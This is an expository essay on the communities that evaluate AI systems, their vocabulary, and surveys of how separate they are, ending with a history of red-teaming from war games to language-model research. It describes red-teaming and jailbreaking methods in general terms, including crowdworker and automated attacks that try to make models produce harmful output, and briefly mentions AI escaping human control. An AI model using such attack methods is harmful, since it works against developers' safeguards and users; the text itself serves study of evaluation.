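# Red-teaming and evaluation communities in AI research, and how their shared vocabulary forms

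## The groups that test AI systems and the basic terms they use

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to learn what they can do, how they fail and how they affect their users. For a long time, the testers were mainly computer scientists who wanted to compare one program with another. After chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it) came into general use, psychologists, economists, security specialists, safety engineers and many amateurs began testing AI systems too. They brought the habits of their own professions, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

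Different groups use the term "capability evaluation" for work with different purposes. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that want to adopt a system need to know whether it can automate a particular task. The same strong result, say on finding flaws in software, might lead a regulator to hold a system back and a company to buy it.

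*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites another definition, in which a capability evaluation covers everything a system can do, including dangerous abilities and abilities its makers never planned. The paper's own definition is also broad, but it excludes studies that measure what happens when people work with a system in real settings. For example, it excludes a company's trial of whether a chatbot saves its staff time, even if the company calls the trial a capability evaluation.

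### The terms

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) argues that evaluating something requires knowing how it will be used. Nobody can judge whether a drinking glass is good, for example, without knowing whether it is for a toddler or for serving wine to the boss. Much AI testing leaves the use unstated. Researchers who invent a new learning method test the resulting model in order to judge the method, which the paper calls learner-centric evaluation. People who want to put the model to work need an application-centric evaluation, which tests how it will behave among particular people and software.

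Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an outside developer's general-purpose model to build a chatbot that answers questions about medicines on the chain's website. Each of the basic terms is easy to apply to this example.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any systematic test of an AI system | Pharmacists read 300 of the chatbot's answers to customers and grade each for accuracy and clarity. |
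| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing systems | The chain puts the same 200 questions to four chatbots, each question asking whether two medicines are safe together, and ranks the chatbots by score. |
| Evals | The name that safety-focused testers give to their own tests, mostly of general-purpose models | Testers check whether the underlying model could help an untrained person make a nerve agent. |
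| Red-teaming | Adversarial probing of a system to find flaws or harmful outputs | Testers pose as customers and try, with false credentials and repeated rewording, to obtain a fatal dose. |
| Audit | An examination of a system, and often of the organisation that runs it, against a stated standard | An outside firm compares the chain's chat logs and complaint records with health-privacy law and lists the breaches. |
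| TEVV | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the engineering vocabulary used by US government bodies | Engineers require the chatbot to pass every message about an overdose to a human within five seconds. They verify that it does so, and validate with pharmacists that the rule serves customers' needs. |

The terms overlap. Burden and colleagues describe red-teaming as a common method within evals, and an auditor may well commission both a benchmark and a red team. They also point to a large set of safety questions, which researchers had language models write, that has the form of a benchmark and the purpose of an eval. They use TEVV in a narrower sense than the table's, to mean a research tradition, rooted in the formal verification of software, whose members try to guarantee a minimum level of performance under stated conditions.

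Carro and colleagues distinguish the standard parts of a benchmark. The task is the problem to be solved, in this case saying whether two medicines are safe together. The test dataset contains the questions and the right answers. The metric is the mathematical function that turns a system's answers into a number. A baseline is a reference for comparing that number, such as the score of the system the chain uses now. They warn against confusing the metric with the quality it is meant to capture, because a tester who does so can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

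Accuracy, the most common metric, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so it counts every mistake equally. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 200 pairs are dangerous and 100 are harmless. One chatbot passes 20 dangerous pairs as safe and makes no other mistakes. Another catches every dangerous pair but wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Both score 180/200, or 90%, although only the first chatbot's mistakes are likely to lead to someone being poisoned. Hutchinson and colleagues found that most metrics commonly used by researchers share this weakness to some degree.

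### The groups

**Benchmark builders** mostly have degrees in computer science and work at universities or in company research laboratories. Burden and colleagues trace their practice to the common task method, which the US defence research agency DARPA used in its speech-recognition programme in the 1980s. DARPA gave all the competing teams the same task and training data but withheld the test data. The government's standards agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the scoring. DARPA could then compare approaches without relying on the teams' own reports of progress, and the teams did not have to agree on a theory of speech. Benchmarks still follow the same reasoning that if the test conditions stay constant, a difference in score must come from the systems.

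Benchmark builders usually consider a result good if it beats the previous highest score. They publish at the large conferences on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading vision and language conferences to see what counted as evidence there. All but five reported an evaluation of a model. The papers typically gave a single figure without error bars and drew their test data from the same source as their training data, and none included a fairness analysis. Hutchinson and colleagues consider these choices reasonable for people who want to know how well a learning method generalises, but poor for anyone about to deploy a product.

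**Security red teams** originated in computer security, where clients pay specialists to break into their systems before criminals do. Their members work for technology companies, consultancies, banks and governments. They look for a working attack and document it so that a colleague can repeat it and the client can fix the flaw. Much of their work stays in confidential reports; the rest appears at security conferences such as Black Hat, DEF CON and USENIX Security. If a chatbot gives one lethal answer in a thousand, a red team reports that answer as a finding, whereas a benchmark builder may record a score of 99.9%.

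**Frontier-evals groups** test the most capable models for dangerous abilities or tendencies. They include METR, a non-profit in California; Apollo Research in London; the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government; and teams inside the model developers. Their staff have backgrounds in machine learning, security and biology. They publish on their own websites, in preprints and in the safety reports that developers release with new models. Success is harder to define for these groups than for the others, because readers of an eval want assurance that the system is safe. Burden and colleagues point out that a tester who finds no flaw has not shown this.

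**Measurement researchers** trained in psychology, educational testing, cognitive science or the social sciences, and most hold university posts. They are wary of inferring ability from a score. If a benchmark builder reports that a system scored 62% on a set of sums, a measurement researcher wants to estimate the underlying arithmetic ability (a "construct") that would explain the score, and looks for evidence that the estimate also predicts results on new sums. Some of their colleagues instead run trials with human participants. In one trial that Burden and colleagues cite, human reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than human ideas but less feasible. The work appears in psychology journals and at AI conferences. Trials with people take so long that a newer model has often replaced the one tested by the time the results are published.

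**Government test engineers** have a background in testing weapons, aircraft, vehicles and other equipment that can kill people when it fails. In the United States they work for NIST, the military's test offices and contractors, and they publish standards, guidance and official reports. They try to establish a documented bound on how often a system fails under specified conditions. An engineer has to understand how the system works to set this bound, and Burden and colleagues note that this understanding is often lacking for general-purpose models.

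**Self-taught jailbreakers** have no common training. They write inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Many do it for fun or for status among their peers, though some collect bounties or take paid contracts. They count a prompt as a good result if it works, preferably on a new model within hours of its release, and they post it on social media, on Reddit or in a Discord chat group. Few record how many attempts failed, so a screenshot may show that a model can produce an output, but not how often it does.

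### How separate groups come to share words

Sociologists and historians of science studied this kind of situation long before anyone tested a chatbot, and three of their concepts are useful here. The first is **epistemic cultures**, a term that the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who also publishes as Karin Knorr, used to describe what she found when she studied particle physicists at CERN near Geneva and molecular biologists in Germany. *Epistemic cultures* (Knorr and Reichmann, 2015) defines these as cultures "of creating and warranting knowledge". Warranting is important because two fields may study neighbouring things and still differ over what settles a question. In the 1970s, sociologists had gone into laboratories to watch scientists construct knowledge. *Culture in global knowledge societies* (Knorr, 2007) focuses instead on how a field builds the machinery it uses to construct knowledge.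 It also extends the idea beyond the single laboratory to wider networks such as global finance, and AI testing is scattered in much the same way.

If the groups that test AI are epistemic cultures, sharing a word should change very little. Each group will define "evaluation" to suit its own instruments and idea of proof, and its members will notice the mismatch only when they try to rely on another group's results. The concept is less helpful in explaining how a word passes from one group to another in the first place.

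Star and Griesemer (1989) examine this in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, an heiress and amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and habitat, and he depended on hobby collectors, trappers, farmers and university administrators to get it. Few of them cared about his theories. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation" and give two reasons why the museum worked without it.

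A **boundary object** is a thing or idea loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and solid enough for all of them to recognise. The map of California was one. Collectors and biologists used the same outline of the state, but the collectors filled it with campsites and trails and the biologists with ecological "life zones". The idea of a species was another, and it was useful because it was vague. Star and Griesemer add that such objects are weakly structured in common use and strongly structured within each group. "Capability" fits that description well, because regulators and buyers can discuss it with each other, while each group uses a much stricter version internally.

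The museum also relied on standard methods. Grinnell required his collectors to record the place and time of every capture in a notebook with a fixed format, which they could fill in without holding any view on evolution. Star and Griesemer stress that he standardised how people worked but not their reasons for doing the work. He could require this because the museum offered money and scientific recognition in return. If their account also holds for AI testing, we would expect loosely defined words to spread furthest among testers, and a test set with a scoring script to spread further than any theory of what it measures. We would also expect a common procedure to need a sponsor with something to offer, as the common task method had.

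Galison's *Trading Zone* examines how separate groups work together closely. It treats theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in twentieth-century physics as distinct communities because they had separate journals, conferences and circles for exchanging drafts. They could disagree about basics. In the early 1900s, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz held that an electron's mass arose entirely from its own electromagnetic field, but Einstein did not. Yet all three accepted Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons as a test of their theories, and Lorentz at one point thought those measurements had refuted him. Galison calls the setting for such limited agreement a **trading zone**, after peoples who exchange goods while attaching different meanings to them.

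Language develops in stages in these places. At MIT's wartime radar laboratory, physicists and electrical engineers shared rooms, and the theorist Julian Schwinger learned to restate his field equations as simple circuit diagrams that engineers could calculate with. Galison compares the result to a pidgin, a simplified contact language with no native speakers. After the war, students learned microwave electronics as its own subject, separate from both field theory and radio engineering. Galison likens this stage to a creole, a pidgin that has become a full language with native speakers. He speculates that a pidgin lasts longer when it draws on three or more languages, because no single one of them can then reabsorb it.

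On this account, AI testers would come to share meanings mainly for the things they have to exchange, such as models, bug reports or results, and their agreement might not extend further. A pidgin is likely to develop on a frontier-evals team where a biologist works with a security engineer. A tester who joins such a team straight from university, having never worked in either field, would be among the first to learn the pidgin as their first professional language.

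Galison, in *Trading with the Enemy*, recommends pressing objections against the concept of a trading zone to find its limits. One objection concerns the comparison with trading peoples. Groups of scientists who share a history, equipment and habits may not differ enough to resemble two foreign peoples, and groups with nothing in common would hardly be doing research together. Both problems can arise among AI testers. Benchmark builders and frontier-evals staff often hold the same degrees and run the same code, while a jailbreaker on Discord and a weapons tester may have little in common beyond the model they test.

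## What surveys and network studies show about how separate the groups are

Researchers have tried to measure the distance between groups of AI testers by comparing the methods in the groups' papers, counting citations, or mapping who writes with whom. Each approach can miss what another would pick up. For example, the similarity of two groups' methods may not show how closely they read each other's work.

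### Six kinds of evaluation research

Burden and colleagues conducted the broadest survey, which they presented at the international AI conference IJCAI in 2025. They gathered a little over 125 papers on AI evaluation, mostly from the previous five years, along with some older tests that researchers still use. They looked for papers unlike the ones they already had, but left out studies of how models work internally, purely theoretical proposals and research on what people think of AI.

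They then labelled each paper on eleven dimensions. Some concern the goal of the evaluation, such as whether the testers report an average or the worst case. Others concern the method, such as whether the tasks are fixed in advance or a person probes the system live. Three concern culture: who carries out the evaluation, what motivates them and which discipline they come from. A paper could have several labels on the same dimension.

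Burden and colleagues compared two papers using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the papers' combined labels that only one of them has. For two sets of labels A and B, it equals 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The distance is 0 when the papers have identical labels and 1 when they have none in common.

Suppose three teams publish studies of the pharmacy chatbot from the previous section, and an annotator labels them on only six dimensions.

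| Dimension | Drug-interaction benchmark | Question set on dangerous advice | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks at | Performance | Safety | Safety |
| How it sums up results | Average | Average | Extreme cases |
| Tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Interactive |
| Standard for judging answers | Objective | Objective | Subjective |
| Evaluators | Researchers | Researchers | Deployers |
| Motivation | Comparison | Assurance | Assurance |

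The benchmark and the question set use eight different labels between them and share four, so their distance is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The question set and the red-team exercise share two out of ten, so their distance is 0.8. The benchmark and the red-team exercise share none, so their distance is 1. On a map of the three studies, the question set would lie between the other two, closer to the benchmark.

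A collection of about 126 papers has nearly 8,000 such distances. Burden and colleagues used them to plot the papers in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar items close together. The papers formed clusters corresponding to six "paradigms", the survey's word for sets of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions.

| Paradigm | Share of papers (number) | Typical evaluators | Main motivation | Example |
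|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 57% (72) | Researchers, from no particular discipline | Comparing systems | ImageNet, a test of image recognition |
| Exploratory | 14% (18) | Researchers in AI and psychology | Understanding behaviour | A test of whether a model trained on "A is B" also learns "B is A" |
| Construct-oriented | 12% (15) | Researchers in psychology and cognitive science | Understanding behaviour | An estimate of mathematical ability from answers to eighth-grade tests |
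| Evals | 10% (13) | Researchers and deployers, some from security and biology | Assurance and understanding | Red-teaming a language model for harmful outputs |
| TEVV | 7.9% (10) | Specialists in control theory | Assurance | Safety tests for self-driving systems |
| Real-world impact | 3.2% (4) | Social scientists | Comparing systems, or people with and without AI | A study of how helpful people find language models for mathematics |

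Researchers in these cultures differ most in what they want from a result. Benchmark builders want to rank systems. Exploratory researchers start from an odd behaviour and design tasks to rule out the possible explanations one by one, much as a psychologist would with an animal. To them, the score matters only if it supports or refutes the hypothesis. Construct-oriented researchers also want to understand the system, but they usually begin with an existing theory of a mental ability. Researchers who study real-world impact borrow the controlled trial from medicine and social science and treat the AI system as the intervention.

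People who run evals and TEVV specialists both want assurance that a system is safe, and both look for extreme cases, but they have different standards of proof. People who run evals commonly probe a system interactively and rely on human judgement of its answers, whereas TEVV specialists want a formal guarantee. Burden and colleagues also found that evals and exploratory studies dealt almost only with large language models, while TEVV dealt mostly with self-driving cars and other systems that act in an environment. The two groups therefore have few chances to find out whether they would reach the same verdict.

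These shares describe the papers in the collection and may not match the field as a whole. Burden and colleagues chose the papers themselves and acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. Groups that publish little, such as corporate security teams, are easy to miss in any survey of papers. The percentages add up to about 104 because the survey assigned 132 paradigm labels to roughly 126 papers. CogBench, which has two labels, uses psychological experiments on language models both to measure defined abilities and to follow up on anecdotes about their behaviour.

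The annotators did not always have a clear choice, either. Burden and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reports separate averages for tasks requiring different abilities. One annotator might call that a set of averages, and another might call it a rough model of how performance depends on ability. They warn that such ambiguities can cause disagreement but do not report how often the annotators disagreed. If a second annotator changed one label, deciding that the question set on dangerous advice was mainly meant to compare chatbots, its distance from the benchmark would fall from 0.5 to 0.29.

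A larger problem is that the same authors assigned both the detailed labels and the paradigms, so some agreement between the two was likely. A stronger test would have outside readers sort the papers without knowing the six categories. The labels also don't show who reads or cites whom. The survey therefore gives good evidence that evaluators work in different ways, but its claim that they work in isolation rests on the authors' knowledge of the literature. They note that developers of the most advanced models commonly combine benchmarks with evals, and that other combinations are still uncommon.

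The six paradigms also do not match the groups in the previous section one for one. The survey treats red-teaming as a method within evals, so security red teams and self-taught jailbreakers have no category of their own. As a result, the survey does not show how separate either group is from a frontier-evals group such as METR.

### Different words and missing citations

Other papers also report the confusion of terms that Burden and colleagues describe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews proposals for better evaluation practice, found heavily overlapping approaches under different names, and vague or overlapping categories even within single papers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that people in AI safety often use "AI evaluation" to mean benchmarks specifically. In the survey by Burden and colleagues, however, safety testers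 are the people most likely to probe a system interactively. Someone who read either work alone could misunderstand what a safety researcher had done in an "evaluation".

Some terms are little known outside the group that coined them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a term basic to much writing on AI safety. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power.

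Testing habits may be just as specific to each group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which one person checked ten papers for worst-case testing. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness included it, as expected, since adversarial testing was their subject. It was absent from the other six, which covered training models on human feedback and the internal workings of models. Ten papers and one reader are far too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits the survey's finding that concern with extremes is found mainly in evals and TEVV.

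*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) offers the closest evidence of who reads whom. It compares two fields that build software to grade the output of language models. Designers of evaluation metrics use the grades to find out how good a model is, while designers of reward models use them to train the model to produce answers with high grades. Both kinds of software have the same kinds of input and output, so one might expect their designers to follow each other's work.

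Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers on reward models and up to 300 on metrics for each year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field per year. He counted a citation as crossing between the fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained a word typical of the other field, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed. Nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with only 15–20% in metrics papers. Gehrmann attributes the lower figure to the variety of topics in metrics research, since a paper on grading summaries will mostly cite work on summarisation.

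The word list is crude and would miss a relevant paper that used neither field's usual terms. But Gehrmann also looked at where the cited papers were published, and found that reward-model researchers cited mainly papers from machine-learning conferences, while metrics researchers drew evenly on several fields. The trends were stable from year to year.

Gehrmann also tested whether this neglect did any harm. One benchmark for reward models had tested whether large language models could tell which of two translations human graders preferred. The models struggled with close cases, and the benchmark's developers concluded that these cases needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any of the metrics that translation researchers already used. Gehrmann ran one that was three years old and far smaller than the best models in the comparison. On hard translations from English into Chinese,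 it chose correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On translations from Chinese into English, it scored 59%, against 77%. The metric was no general replacement for the language models, but the developers had overlooked a small, existing tool that worked well for part of their problem.

Both fields belong to machine learning, and their members often have similar training, but this evidently does not ensure that they read each other's work. Groups as far apart as weapons testers and jailbreakers have much less training in common.

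### Safety research and ethics research

The two largest studies of separation in AI research compare AI safety with AI ethics. Safety researchers mainly study how to control increasingly capable systems, and many worry about catastrophe. Ethics researchers mainly study bias, accountability and harms from systems already in use. Evaluators work in both fields, but neither study measures how separate the groups of evaluators are from each other.

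Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They identified papers by keyword, counting "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "dangerous capabilities evaluation" as safety, and "fairness metrics" and "algorithmic audit" as ethics. The study can therefore show something about contact between a tester who tries to extract a bomb recipe from a model and an auditor who checks a hiring tool for racial bias. It groups security red-teamers and frontier-evals researchers together under safety, so it cannot reveal a gap between those two.

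Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In a trial, their keyword search caught most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so they had a language model reject papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance. But 0.925 is exactly 111 matching decisions divided by 120, with no discount for chance, so the real kappa was presumably lower.

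They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors in the same category. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work only on safety or only on ethics. The divide looks less sharp in their own classification of the 4,564 authors in the network, where 27% had only safety keywords in their papers, 22% had only ethics keywords, and 51% had both. It is unclear from the definition of the 83.1% figure how collaborations involving authors with both were counted.

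If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have never written a paper together but have both written with Ben, the shortest path between them in the co-authorship network runs through Ben. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers passed through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people. They conclude that communication between the fields depends on a handful of brokers.

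In any network, though, people with many connections lie on many shortest paths. Roytburg and Miller allowed for this by comparing the real network with two kinds of randomised network. In one, they kept all the collaborations and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they shuffled the collaborations but kept each author's number of co-authors the same.

| Network | Paths through the top 1% | Paths through the top 5% | Paths through the top 5% after removal of 100 authors |
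|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% | 81.8% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% | 77.5% |
| Collaborations rearranged | 38.3% | 77.0% | 44.2% |

The shuffled labels are the more useful comparison because they remove the divide between safety and ethics and leave everything else in place. With the labels shuffled, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so only about five of the 58 percentage points are due to the divide itself. The rest reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few very well-connected people at the centre.

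The removal test also calls for caution. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, and they describe the exchange between the fields as extremely fragile. The same happened in both randomised networks, so the removal itself probably explains the drop. The figure also measures only paths that run through the leading brokers, so the fields can still be connected when it is zero. The share of links within a category rose only from 83.1% to 85.8% after the removal.

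The distances between authors also suggest a moderate gap. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels had been random. Yet ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected to each other within five steps (15.0% of pairs) than to safety researchers. Within seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

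Co-authorship data leave out people who use each other's work without writing together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked instead at what papers discuss. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from an earlier collection of safety publications and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They included preprints, which frontier-evals groups often use and which Roytburg and Miller had excluded.

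A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brought ideas from both fields into one framework). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, giving four modes. Papers low on both scores are "disengaged". "Radical confrontation" means high engagement and low integration, as when an ethics paper argues that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. "Compartmentalized coexistence" means low engagement and high integration, with the concerns of both fields side by side and little discussion of where they conflict. "Critical bridging" means high scores on both.

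The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, it assigned 72 to coexistence, 59 to bridging and 32 to confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could receive the label just for being about something else. For example, a study of errors in facial recognition has little reason to discuss an AI system that escapes human control. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

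It is also hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), a study of biologists who simulate individual cells or organisms, also found largely distinct communities. It cautions that such separation can't be called unusually strong without a comparison with other fields, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not provide.

Their check of the language model was only partly independent. They scored 272 papers: all 172 that the model had at first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged papers. Agreement between their scores and the model's was moderate at best, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62,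 but these higher values partly reflect the influence of the model's reasons on the checkers. The random sample was also small. Each of its 100 papers stood for about 34 disengaged ones, so three papers wrongly classed as disengaged would suggest about 100 such errors in the full collection, though more than 90% of the papers would still be disengaged.

Among the 163 papers that did engage or integrate, the most common theme was whether evaluations can support the claims based on them. It appeared in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. According to one ethics paper, many benchmarks don't clearly define what they are supposed to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. A safety paper found that tools for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might be detecting something else, such as the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields'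 largest opportunity to work together is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

That agreement comes from about 123 papers, or 3.5% of the collection, and another language model identified the themes without an independent human check. The theme was also most common in the coexistence papers, which tend to raise the other field's concerns without working through them. Contact between the fields was rarest in technical work. About a fifth of the disengaged papers worked on making systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontation papers did.

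These results suggest that red-teamers and fairness auditors probably coauthor papers less often than they would if the divide did not matter, and that they seldom discuss each other's arguments, even though some of them have the same doubts about their tests. The results don't show how separate METR researchers are from NIST engineers, or how separate either group is from jailbreakers on Discord.

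### Reasons for separation

Some separation is useful. Burden and colleagues point out that each paradigm serves a different need. A self-driving car company needs the strong guarantees of TEVV, while a company with a pet-recognition app can make do with a benchmark of typical photographs. Few people could learn formal verification, clinical-trial design and computer security well enough to practise all three. Specialists can go further in one, provided somebody else can combine their results.

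Different methods also help expose each other's mistakes. If a benchmark, a red team and a trial with human participants all reveal the same weakness in a system, the finding is more convincing than if it came from three benchmarks with the same flaw. This works only if the groups have kept some independence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue similarly that forcing a synthesis of whole fields could dilute lines of research that are valuable because they are separate. They add that staying out of the quarrel between safety and ethics can protect a laboratory's funding from political disputes.

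Gehrmann wants metrics and reward models to come closer together, but makes an exception because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a developer trains a model to score well on a grading program and then evaluates it with the same program, a high grade may show only that the model has learned the program's weaknesses. The people who grade the finished model therefore need a tool that its trainers have not used as a target.

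The usual harms of separation are that researchers reinvent what neighbouring fields already have, as Gehrmann's translation example suggests, and that nobody works on problems that fall between two fields. Little is known about how these harms compare with the benefits. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* measured how little biologists in different subfields cite each other, but not whether this made their research worse. The two studies of safety and ethics research didn't measure the effect on research quality either.

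Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend joint work on particular problems and leave open whether the two communities should merge. For example, ethics and safety researchers could study together whether a filter against toxic language makes a model treat minority groups worse, without agreeing on which risks matter most. Contributors to the museum that Star and Griesemer studied cooperated in the same limited way.

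## Red-teaming: a military and security term taken into language-model research

Red-teaming began as a way to test war plans. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and language-model researchers later took it from them. In all three fields a red team plays the adversary, but the fields differ in what the team attacks and how it knows it has succeeded.

### From war games to computer security

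Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century trained with *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for their own troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of modern red and blue teams to this game. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) explains that the US military later coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in exercises. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour red.

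These teams attacked a plan and succeeded if they found a weakness that the planners had missed. They reported to commanders who could still change the plan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies applied the method to intelligence judgements as well. The CIA set up a unit called Red Cell, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question shared assumptions and consider alternatives. A team of this kind can work by questioning a judgement, without breaking into anything. Gillespie and colleagues mention a parallel in the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who from the thirteenth century argued against candidates for sainthood.

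Computer security specialists used the term for more literal attacks. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s, and organisations in the 1990s hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The adversary was now an intruder, such as a thief or saboteur, and the target was a whole organisation, including its networks, buildings and staff. A red team might try to deceive staff with a fraudulent email, for example. The team succeeded if it reached an agreed objective, such as copying the payroll, and it also tested whether the defenders (the "blue team") noticed. It reported to the organisation that had commissioned the exercise.

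Security specialists distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, in which experts look for working ways into a computer system. A red team starts with a particular adversary and looks for the system's vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) also cites a warning from earlier security research that red-teaming "is not an audit". If people treat it as one, they may share less of what they know about their weaknesses.

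### The call for a community of AI red-teamers

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt red-teaming. The group came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and was looking for ways to let outsiders check developers' claims about their systems. A company's claim that its system is safe is easier to believe if the company has paid skilled people to try to disprove it.

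Brundage and colleagues defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. This definition covers the term's military and security uses as well as its use in language-model research. The definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI is worded similarly but also counts harmful or discriminatory outputs as flaws.

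Some AI laboratories already had red teams in 2020, but few developers had expertise in threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, what they would want and what they could do). Brundage and colleagues therefore suggested "a community of AI red teaming professionals" from different organisations. Its members would concentrate on one fairly well-defined part of AI, and could publish good practice, study past cases and organise workshops. Small companies could share the cost of a team that none could afford alone, and people who had tested many systems would recognise attacks that worked on several.

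The proposal did not settle how much of AI such a community should cover or how it would handle trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of self-driving car makers, which could learn a lot from one another's failures but compete fiercely and want to keep their designs private. A close-knit community might also settle on a single testing method, overlook the problems that method misses, and give everyone a false sense of security.

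### The language-model version

Two papers from 2022 set a pattern for much of the later work on language models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited several hundred crowdworkers without special training. As Gillespie and colleagues recount, the researchers told them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation and to assess its replies for harmful content. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks so that others could use them to test their own models. The attacks covered harms unevenly because some workers kept returning to the same kind of harm, which was easy to produce.

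In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated the attacks. One model wrote test questions, a second answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive replies. The method doesn't need a person for each attempt, so its scale depends mainly on computing power. But the researchers trained the classifier on an existing collection of hostile conversations with chatbots, and Feffer and colleagues point out that such collections contain only certain kinds of offensive reply. The classifier could therefore miss unfamiliar kinds, however many questions the first model wrote.

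Neither exercise involved a break-in. Developers invite the public to send text to these models, so the attacker can be an ordinary user.

| | Military | Computer security | Language-model research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An enemy state, played by the military's own people | An intruder, such as a thief or saboteur | Anyone who can send the model text |
| What the team attacks | A plan and the assumptions behind it | An organisation's networks, buildings and staff | The model's behaviour |
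| What counts as success | A weakness that the planners missed | Reaching an agreed objective | An output that a person or program judges harmful |
| Who gets the report | The commanders responsible for the plan | The organisation that commissioned the test | The developer, and sometimes other researchers through a paper or dataset |

The change in what counts as success has caused the most trouble. A security team either obtains a target such as the payroll file or does not, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is hateful, dangerous or merely rude. The result of a language-model exercise therefore depends on who judges it.

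### Six exercises under one name

By 2024, developers often announced that they had red-teamed a new model before its release. To find out what these announcements meant, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six red-teaming exercises they found through published reports and news stories.

| System and organiser | What the team looked for | Who attacked | What became public |
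|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, Anthropic | Harmful replies in general | Crowdworkers | All 38,961 attacks |
| Gopher, DeepMind | Offensive replies and leaks of personal information | Another language model | Some examples |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | Risk areas that the developer chose and revised as results came in | Experts | Some examples |
| Bing Chat, Microsoft | At first the underlying model's abilities, then the risk areas that emerged | Experts | No specific examples |
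| Claude 2, Anthropic | Risks to national security | Experts | No specific examples |
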